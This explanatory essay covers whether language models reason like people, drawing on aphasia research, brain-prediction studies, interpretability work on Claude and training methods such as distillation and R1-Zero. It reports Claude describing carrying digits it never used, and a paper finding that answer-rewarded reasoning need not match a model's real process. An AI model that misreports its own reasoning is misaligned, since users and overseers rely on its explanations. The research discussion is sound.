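Language can also remain intact when reasoning is impaired. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome often have an intellectual disability but close to typical language, and some people with brain damage speak normally but have trouble solving problems. Fluent speech is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning even in people. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of brain and AI researchers, asks whether AI systems should keep reasoning separate from language, as the brain seems to.

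If people use language mainly to communicate, it makes sense that they leave so much out. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that ambiguity suits communication, whereas people's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous. So the omissions that make it hard to recover a writer's thinking from text also help make language efficient.

### What language contributes to thinking

Lupyan and colleagues argue that this account conflicts with other evidence. They cite Baldo and colleagues (2015), who found that people with aphasia did worse on reasoning problems that don't seem to involve words. Koemeda-Lutz and colleagues (1987) found that people with aphasia had trouble with tasks such as recognising that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. Other experiments show that people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and have more trouble learning rules when something interferes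 with their use of language.

The two sides disagree about whether aphasia damages reasoning, but their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. The language areas lie close to areas that people use for reasoning, and a stroke often damages both, so a group of patients can reason worse on average even if losing language isn't the cause. A single person who reasons well after losing language is enough to show that reasoning is possible without it. Language could still help people reason, and the experiments on category names test whether it does.

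Timing also matters, because the men in Varley's study had used language for most of their lives before the damage. Even if a child needs number words to learn exact quantities, an adult who loses the words might keep the concept. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language may likewise be important mainly while people develop the ability to understand others' beliefs. Adults with aphasia generally have no great difficulty with this, but deaf children who grow up without a sign language do.

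Fedorenko and colleagues interpret the evidence from deaf children differently, emphasising that people who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Both descriptions can be true. These children also miss years of conversation and the information in it, so their delays don't show that the thinking itself has to be in words.

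If the brain's language areas are inactive during a task, that likewise doesn't show that the ability developed without language. Lupyan and colleagues make this point with language models, which develop specialised circuits for grammar. A model probably uses quite different mechanisms to diagnose a patient, but its medical ability still depends on language because it learned medicine from text.

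Fedorenko's evidence is mostly about what people's brains do while they think, whereas Lupyan's main claim is about where people's concepts come from. A model could therefore learn concepts such as exact number from text, as Lupyan and colleagues propose, without learning the processes that people use to reason with those concepts. Comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data would test Lupyan's view more directly. Lupyan and colleagues predict that the networks without language would do poorly at analogies and at reasoning about other people's minds.

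(Some linguists give language a much larger role. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself.)

### Predicting brain activity from a model

Researchers have compared models with brains by using a model's internal activity to predict brain activity. They record a person's brain activity while the person reads or hears sentences, then run the same sentences through the model. They use part of the data to fit a formula that predicts each brain measurement as a weighted sum of the model's activity, then test the formula on the rest.

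Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect formula would predict them imperfectly. Researchers estimate the best result the noise allows and report the model's result as a share of it. Suppose the noise limits the correlation between predicted and recorded activity to 0.32, and the model reaches 0.30. Its score is 0.30/0.32, or about 94%, although the formula leaves most of the recorded variation unexplained.

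*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested 43 language models this way. When people read sentences, the best models predicted nearly all the variation in brain activity that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. The researchers took this as a sign that the brain's language system is built for prediction.

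Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, studied the timing of brain activity in nine people with epilepsy who listened to a half-hour podcast with electrodes on their brains. The activity contained information about a word before the speaker said it, and activity after the word depended on how surprising the word was. Some of the early signal may come from the preceding words, since "salt and" is already a strong clue to "pepper". The results suggest that people and models both predict words, but they could do it by different steps.

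*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the very high scores, arguing that much of the apparent match comes from how researchers analysed the data. Brain scans change slowly, so a scan usually resembles the one taken a few seconds before. If researchers assign sentences at random to the fitting and test sets, most test sentences have close neighbours in the fitting set. A formula can then do well using only the time of each scan. In an earlier paper, the same group found that a simple formula of this kind beat the language models on the data Schrimpf and colleagues used.

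When the group kept whole stretches of text out of the fitting set, a trained model still predicted some brain activity. But most of its success came from sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage and the meanings of individual words, and only a small part from how the words fitted together. Sentence length and position were enough to explain why an untrained network had also scored surprisingly well in the original study.

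Simple features don't explain everything. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a language model to pick new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the language areas. The sentences had the intended effects, even in people whose brain data played no part in the selection. The timing of the scans can't easily explain this result.

Even so, a good fit to the language areas would be little evidence about reasoning if Fedorenko and colleagues are right that people mostly reason elsewhere in the brain. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed models through training and found a pattern consistent with this. The models' match with the language areas tracked their grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge and reasoning. Once the models predicted text better than people do, further improvement no longer went with a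 closer match. Larger models similarly stopped being better at predicting reading times.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Tracing the circuits inside a model gives better evidence of how it produces its answers than matching its activity to brain scans does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a simplified copy of the network from units that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and traced how these units influence one another. They then checked their findings by altering the matching activity in the real model. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

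One of their examples is 36 + 59. At school, children learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. Claude instead used two paths at the same time:

- One path worked with the approximate sizes of the numbers and estimated a total of about 92.
- The other looked only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

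The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without carrying anything.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The training text contains many sums with their answers and many explanations of how to carry, which helps account for both Claude's answer and its false explanation. A model lowers its loss by predicting both kinds of text, but nothing in that training requires its explanation to describe what the network does.

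People also give false accounts of their own thinking. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare Claude's explanation of addition with such cases in their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene et al., 2026), a set of responses to a newer study of Claude. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Dehaene and Naccache say that people's introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking.

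Claude doesn't add 36 and 59 by carrying, the method taught in school, but this alone doesn't show that it differs from people. An adult doing the sum in her head might add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Stronger evidence of a difference is that Claude computes a rough total and an exact last digit in parallel and then combines them, which isn't how people usually describe doing a sum. People do use rough totals and last digits to check answers, though, and will reject 36 + 59 = 94 because the last digit is wrong.

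The last-digit path was a small piece of learned arithmetic that the model could use in very different texts, not just in written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the same unit for "6 plus 9" active when the model predicted the year of a journal article. The journal began in 1960, so its 36th volume came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

Studies of other models have also found methods unlike the one in schoolbooks. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that models do arithmetic by combining many rough rules. For example, one part of a network might make every answer between 90 and 100 more likely, while another does the same for every answer that ends in 5. No single rule solves the sum, but more rules support the right answer than any other. The network that plays Othello similarly combines many small rules about groups of squares.

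Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that some models represent numbers on a spiral and add them by something like turning a dial. To add 9 to 6 on a dial with ten positions, you start at 6 and move 9 places, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Other dials, including one with 100 positions, help determine the rest of the number.

Carrying suits a person who can handle only a few digits at once and has a pencil to keep track of them. It suits a network less well, because a network has to produce the answer in a fixed number of layers and can run thousands of small computations in parallel in each one. As Kulveit points out, the limits on a system affect which method it learns. For two-digit sums, the network's limits lead it away from the schoolbook method.

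### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Poetry provides a counterexample, because a model can plan a rhyme in advance, as a human writer might. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. It ended that line with "rabbit". Before it began the line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

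In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a later model. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already present in the model's activity at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme affects the words before it.

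Both models learned to plan, although they were trained to predict one token at a time. A poet who has "light" in mind as a rhyme chooses the earlier words to lead up to it. Those words are evidence of the plan, and a model predicts them better if it has also worked out the likely rhyme. The text "36 + 59 = 95" contains no evidence of carrying a 1, and the text in the map task, where next-token prediction failed, contains none of the backward search. Text can therefore teach a model some human procedures, at least roughly, when the steps affect the words people write.

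The model works in the same order as a poet, picking a rhyme and then writing towards it. The experiments don't show that the model finds its rhymes the way a poet does, for example by sounding out words.

### Words a model is ready to say

The planned rhyme belongs to a larger set of representations that Gurnee and colleagues found in several Claude models. Like the researchers who rotated word directions from one model into another, they looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated

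*J* = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

The fraction is a derivative, which measures how much a small change in one layer's activity changes the last layer's activity. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts and includes effects on later tokens. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J* estimates its effect on the last layer. The model's usual final step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ranking the tokens by score gives a list of words that the model is, in effect, ready to output.

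A change in activity might make the model output "lightning" in one text for reasons specific to that text, so the method averages over many texts to keep the effects that hold across them. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and call the part of the activity it picks out the J-space.

The lens often finds words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps in other tasks:

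| Task | Swap | Usual output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of "small", in Chinese | "big" to "long", in English | Chinese word for "big" | Chinese word for "long" |
| Name the old currency where a passage's language is spoken | "Spanish" to "French" | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" to "French" | Spanish | Spanish |

On 50 questions that needed an unspoken middle step, swapping that step for another produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. This counts against another possible explanation for the changed answers, that the activity for "spider" already contained some of the activity for "8".

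A single swap could also change the answers to several different questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across the full set of tests, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They failed most often where the original word was weakly present in the J-space.

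In the last row of the table, the swap had no effect, and the model kept writing fluent Spanish even though the researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Another test used the character count that Claude relies on to break lines. The count didn't appear in the J-space while the model was only continuing the text. It did appear when the researchers asked for the length of the line, and changing it there changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same kind of change had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

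Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify reviews as positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But with the most extensive version, it answered almost none of the questions with an unspoken middle step correctly, and it became much worse at analogies, translation and writing sonnets. The altered model was loosely like the people who speak fluently but have trouble with reasoning, although translation and sonnets are language tasks too. Developers hadn't built this division between the abilities it kept and those it lost into the network.

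After this change, the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Written steps seem to partly substitute for the J-space, much as writing numbers down helps a person who can't keep them all in mind.

In multi-step arithmetic, too, a model may go through the same intermediate results as a person but calculate each one differently. Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. In its J-space, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. A person would normally calculate the same numbers in the same order. But if Opus adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, it gets from 4 + 17 to 21 by a method that people don't use.

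### How far the likeness to a human workspace goes

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, an account of how people become conscious of information. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly without the person's awareness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture and breathing without her noticing. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited room, where many other processes can use it. The reader can then talk about it, keep it in mind or reason with it.

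Several measurements fit this description. The J-space usually contains about 25 active word directions and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Instructions also partly controlled what the J-space contained. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was in its J-space as it wrote. When told to ignore a topic, it still represented the topic more often than if nobody had mentioned it, as people do when they try not to think of something.

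Dehaene and colleagues, including Naccache, who helped Dehaene develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. In their first draft, however, they objected that nobody had yet shown what they call ignition. In people, this is the sudden change in brain activity that separates a faint image that enters awareness from one that doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by giving a model a blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activity changed gradually with the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other.

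Large differences remain. Brain areas send signals back and forth, which can keep a thought going, while a model's activity passes through its layers once for each token. A person's memory of what was in the workspace fades within seconds, but a model can retrieve activity from any earlier token in its input. The theory also requires the workspace to connect separate specialised processes, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified any in Claude. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

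Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, raise a more basic doubt in the same commentary. They accept that a model can both reason with and report some of its representations, but they aren't yet convinced that these representations form one connected system. The lens picks out activity that affects what a model will say, so it would tend to find such activity even if separate mechanisms produced different parts of it. Gurnee and colleagues also can't yet explain how information gets into the J-space.

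Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. In the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. None of this evidence settles whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and Hugging Face's article concludes that the results don't answer it.

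The workspace is already present in the base model, so predicting existing data was enough to produce it. (The data may have included more than text, since these models can also interpret images.) Post-training adds the assistant's point of view, such as concern about a user's message. Nobody designed the network to keep a small set of reusable results, and the training text doesn't describe how to build such a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and networks may both arrive at this arrangement because it is a good way to reason flexibly, in which case the likeness wouldn't have to come from imitating people.

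The contents of the two workspaces also seem to differ. People can think with pictures and planned movements as well as words, and the men in Varley's study could calculate with very little grammar. The J-space consists of words, some of which were English even for the Chinese question about opposites. This difference may be partly an effect of the method, because the lens can only find ideas that correspond to a single token. But Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that the difference could be real, because a language model can act only by producing tokens. They predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace.

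## Training experiments that supply the reasoning writing leaves out

A model can learn to plan a rhyme because the words before the rhyme contain evidence of the plan. Most published reasoning contains much less evidence of how the writer found it. Here is a finished proof that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 for every whole number *n*:

1. *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1).
2. These are three whole numbers in a row, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3.
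3. Their product is therefore a multiple of 6.

The person who found it might have started by trying 2, 3 and 4, which give 6, 24 and 60, so the claim looks true. She splits the job into showing that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 2 and that it is a multiple of 3. The first part is easy, because *n*³ and *n* are either both even or both odd. For the second, she writes *n* as 3*k* + 1 and starts expanding the cube, but it gets messy and she gives up. Then she works backwards and asks what kind of product always contains a multiple of 3. Three whole numbers in a row would do, so she looks for a way to write *n*³ − *n* like that and finds one. She checks it with *n* = 4, and 3 × 4 × 5 is 60.

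The proof begins with the last thing she found. A model that trains on the proof has to predict that first line from the claim alone, with no record of what led to it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed outcome of a much longer thought process, and suggest that this may be one reason models need so much of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, similarly objects that the example answers people write for post-training often leave out reflection and checking.

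Researchers have tried to supply the missing reasoning steps by copying them from a stronger model, having a model guess them, and rewarding a model for finding its own.

### Copying answers

After ChatGPT came out, many developers hoped to nearly match it by training small open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers, who weren't told which model wrote which answer, rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

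Tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving gave a different result. On every one, the copies did no better than the models had done before the extra training, and sometimes they did worse. The scores on a set of factual questions, where ChatGPT got 31, show what copying could and couldn't do:

| Extra training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
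| ChatGPT's answers on all sorts of subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The copies learned mostly style from the general collection. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. In one example, the copy answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

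Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, which uses about a thousand times more text than they used to train the copies. They also warn that training a model to state facts it didn't learn in pretraining may teach it to guess. The copies resemble the pupil who learned what a correct workbook solution looks like without thinking about the problem.

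### Copying the working

By 2025, copying gave much better results, at least in mathematics. Developers were now copying a reasoning model's long chains of thought, including its checks and changes of direction. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for models that learned from a public collection of 350,000 examples produced by DeepSeek-R1. The table compares these models with the ordinary chat versions that the models' developers released. MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems, and AIME is a difficult American contest for high-school students.

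| Model | MATH-500, chat version | MATH-500, after copying R1 | AIME 2024, chat version | AIME 2024, after copying R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.6% | 79.6% | 3.1% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 59.8% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.1% | 89.0% | 8.1% | 50.5% |

Several things had changed since 2023. The examples now included the working, which makes the answer easier to learn. In the proof about *n*³ − *n*, the first line is hard to predict from the claim alone, but much easier after "look for three whole numbers in a row". There was also far more text to imitate, about 2 billion tokens instead of 150 million. And mathematics depends less on knowing many separate facts than the 2023 questions did.

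The models trained to copy the reasoning had improved too, and this seems to matter a lot. Wang and colleagues pretrained their own model on only 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, then trained it on the same R1 examples. It scored 33.8% on MATH-500 and 1.0% on AIME, far below the smaller Qwen model in the table. Llama's modest gain on AIME may have a similar cause, since Wang and colleagues think it was pretrained on less reasoning-heavy text. Copying worked solutions apparently helps most when a model already has most of the skills those solutions use.

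### Guessing the thoughts behind a text

Copying reasoning requires a model that already reasons well. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) tries to avoid this requirement by using ordinary text to score a model's thoughts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) explains that the model generates a short thought, enclosed in special markers, after every token of a passage and uses it to help predict the next tokens. Reinforcement learning then makes the helpful thoughts more likely.

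Suppose a model has read "*n*³ − *n* =" and gives the right continuation a probability of 1/64, a loss of 6 bits. If the thought "try three numbers in a row" raises the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. Training reinforces the thought because it lowered the loss, so nobody has to mark an answer as right or wrong. *Quiet-STaR* reports better performance on reasoning tests. But generating thoughts wastes computation on most tokens, which don't need them. *Fast Quiet-STaR* therefore trains in stages, ending with a model that predicts tokens without generating thoughts first.

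Ruan and colleagues had a model write out the missing thoughts before training. They split web pages about mathematics into chunks of around eight sentences, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each chunk. They then trained a second model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), on the chunks and thoughts together. The thought came before the chunk about half the time, so that TinyLlama learned to use thoughts to predict text, and after it the rest of the time, so that it also learned to infer thoughts from text.

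TinyLlama trained on 480 million tokens of web pages and 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts, going over them about five times for a total of 8 billion tokens. A longer training run would have been an unfair advantage, so the comparison models also had a budget of 8 billion tokens. (GSM8K is a set of school word problems.)

| What TinyLlama trained on | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
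| 8 billion tokens of different web pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's rewordings of the pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Its rewordings with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The pages with its guesses at the thoughts behind them | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The inferred thoughts improved TinyLlama more than 8 billion tokens of fresh human writing did. But rewordings with reasoning steps account for about 70% of the gain on MATH over repeated pages, so much of the benefit came from having GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in the training data in any form. Matching each thought to the text it explains also helped, since the scores fell to 22.4% and 20.2% when the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks. The 8-billion-token count also excludes the computation GPT-4o-mini used to write the thoughts.

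GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama, so it may simply have passed on some of its own ability. To reduce its role, Ruan and colleagues used its thoughts for only a small starting set, of 240 million tokens of web pages. TinyLlama then wrote four possible thoughts for each chunk of a larger collection. A program picked one at random, with the odds in proportion to

*w* = *p*(*Z*, *X*) / *q*(*Z* | *X*)

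where *X* is the text, *Z* is the thought, *p*(*Z*, *X*) is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the text, and *q*(*Z* | *X*) is the probability that it writes this thought after seeing the text. The weight favours simple thoughts that make the text more probable. A thought that just copied the text wouldn't help, because the thought would then be as improbable as the text was. The researchers retrained the original TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. Its MATH score rose for three rounds, and it did better than models trained on the raw text alone.

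A model can therefore recover some useful reasoning from finished text when thoughts are judged only by how well they predict that text. This result comes from one small model and one subject, and the model needed GPT-4o-mini to get started. The recovered thoughts may not be the ones the writer had. The thought "Try three numbers in a row" helps predict the proof even if the writer remembered the factorisation from school.

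Wang and colleagues used a simpler method on a larger scale. An open model read each whole document and wrote an expert's thoughts about it, which the researchers added to the end. They then trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The model trained with the added thoughts had only about a third as many documents in its data, because the thoughts took up the rest of the tokens.

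| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 100 billion | 19.2% | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Text with added thoughts | 100 billion | 50.1% | 21.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 47.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |

The model trained with the thoughts did better at mathematics than Llama, which had trained on 150 times as much text. It still had less knowledge of the world, as expected from training on so much less human writing. The thoughts also helped when documents were scarce. In another test, both models had only 10 billion tokens of documents and trained for 40 billion tokens. The ordinary model went through the documents four times and mostly stopped improving, while the model with the thoughts kept improving.

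These gains don't all come from human writing, though. The model that Wang and colleagues used to write thoughts in their analysis was a small one that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1, and R1 had learned partly from being told which of its answers were right. (*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also relies on a teacher model, which inserts thoughts at suitable points inside the text.)

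### Learning from checked answers

Before training R1, DeepSeek experimented with a model called R1-Zero, which had no examples of reasoning to copy after pretraining. The company started with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. It told the model to reason before answering but not how to reason. The model made 16 attempts at each question. It earned a reward for a correct final answer, whatever the reasoning looked like, and a separate reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer.

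Leaving the format reward aside, each attempt gets a score that depends on how the other attempts at the same question did:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

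Over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It scored 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. (Current models do much better, but they have also had a lot of other training.) Its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. It checked its work more and tried more alternatives, and at one stage in training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often.

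Some of this resembles the searching for a proof that writers leave out. But the training rewarded right answers, not thinking like a person. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which few of its readers would do. When DeepSeek later added a reward for sticking to one language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance got slightly worse.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model rewarded only for its final answer doesn't have to use the reasoning it writes. One of the paper's tests gives a second model the reasoning, with and without the question, and checks whether it arrives at a different answer. If it does, the reasoning doesn't point clearly to one answer by itself. The paper concludes that rewarding right answers isn't enough to make written reasoning checkable or necessary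 to the result. R1-Zero's higher scores therefore show that its answers improved, but they are weaker evidence that it follows the procedure it describes.

R1-Zero started from a base model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out good ones. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even the base model wasn't a clean test of what human writing teaches.

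### What more attempts reveal

If reinforcement learning picks out good solutions from those the base model already produces, it may not be teaching the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@*k*. A problem counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. When each attempt has a probability *p* of success,

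pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving problem A on each attempt and a 2% chance of solving problem B. Training raises its chance on A to 90% but lowers its chance on B to zero. These invented figures give the following results:

| Attempts per problem | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
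| 1 | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 56% | 28% | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model still can't solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. For programming and images, the starting models had already had some post-training. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems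 solved within 256 attempts.

A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard GSM8K school problems it answered, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, excluding an ambiguous case. The samples are small, but guessing can't explain most of these successes. It is also almost impossible for a computer program to pass a full set of tests by luck.

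Yue and colleagues also tested whether copying has the same limit as reinforcement learning. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both were given, so it had learned something from R1 that the base model didn't produce even occasionally. They conclude that copying a stronger model can introduce new patterns of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning only makes existing ones more likely.

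Byrnes, who credits pretraining with nearly all of a model's ability, makes a similar argument in a 2026 interview with Liron on the podcast *Doom Debates*. If a base model needs about a thousand attempts to find what the model finds on its first attempt after reinforcement learning, that training has contributed about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Pretraining contributes hundreds or thousands of bits. He adds that he doesn't work at an AI company and may not know about the best methods.

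### Whether better odds amount to a new ability

Ten bits can make a large practical difference. A thousand attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the right one, and a person who asks for a proof usually wants one proof that works. The gains also multiply over a long problem. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it can do every step but will complete the whole solution only about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time.

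*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can already do, which the model can then combine into long solutions that were absent before. The paper also cites several studies that, contrary to Yue's, found a substantial rise in pass@*k* after training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Their experiments used openly available methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion.

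The case for a limit starts with the problems that a model gets wrong in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems most need new reasoning, yet the model learns nothing from them. Training on the other problems makes the model's attempts more alike, so it may lose a rare solution it used to find. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can get past this limit. Its test for success is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't solve in the same large number of attempts.

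By that standard, the disagreement is partly about how researchers train the models, not only about what reinforcement learning can do in principle. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. It tests the rival explanations side by side on one model and, according to its subtitle, reinforcement learning contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make".

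### What the base model needs to have learned

Reinforcement learning works better on some base models than on others, and part of the reason seems to be how they go about a problem before the training starts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), by Gandhi and others, looks at four habits. The person who proved that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 used all of them:

- Verification: she checked the factorisation with *n* = 4.
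- Backtracking: she gave up on expanding the cube.
- Setting subgoals: she dealt with 2 and 3 separately.
- Backward chaining: she asked what kind of product would give her the 3.

Models that already tended to show these habits improved more with reinforcement learning. Models that lacked them also improved a lot after a small amount of training on examples of the habits. The researchers conclude that the habits help cause the improvement. Finished proofs contain few examples of them, but people sometimes write down their mistakes and corrections in places like forum threads and worked lessons, so a model can learn some of these habits from text.

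DeepSeek's results suggest that a base model needs few examples to start reasoning at length. One intermediate version of R1, which had learned from a few thousand conversational solutions, scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.6% for R1-Zero at the start of its training. The next version, after reinforcement learning, scored 74.0%. A few thousand examples can't have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, they showed it how to use mathematics it had already learned. (The examples may have drawn on reasoning that R1-Zero found, in which case feedback had a part in them too.)

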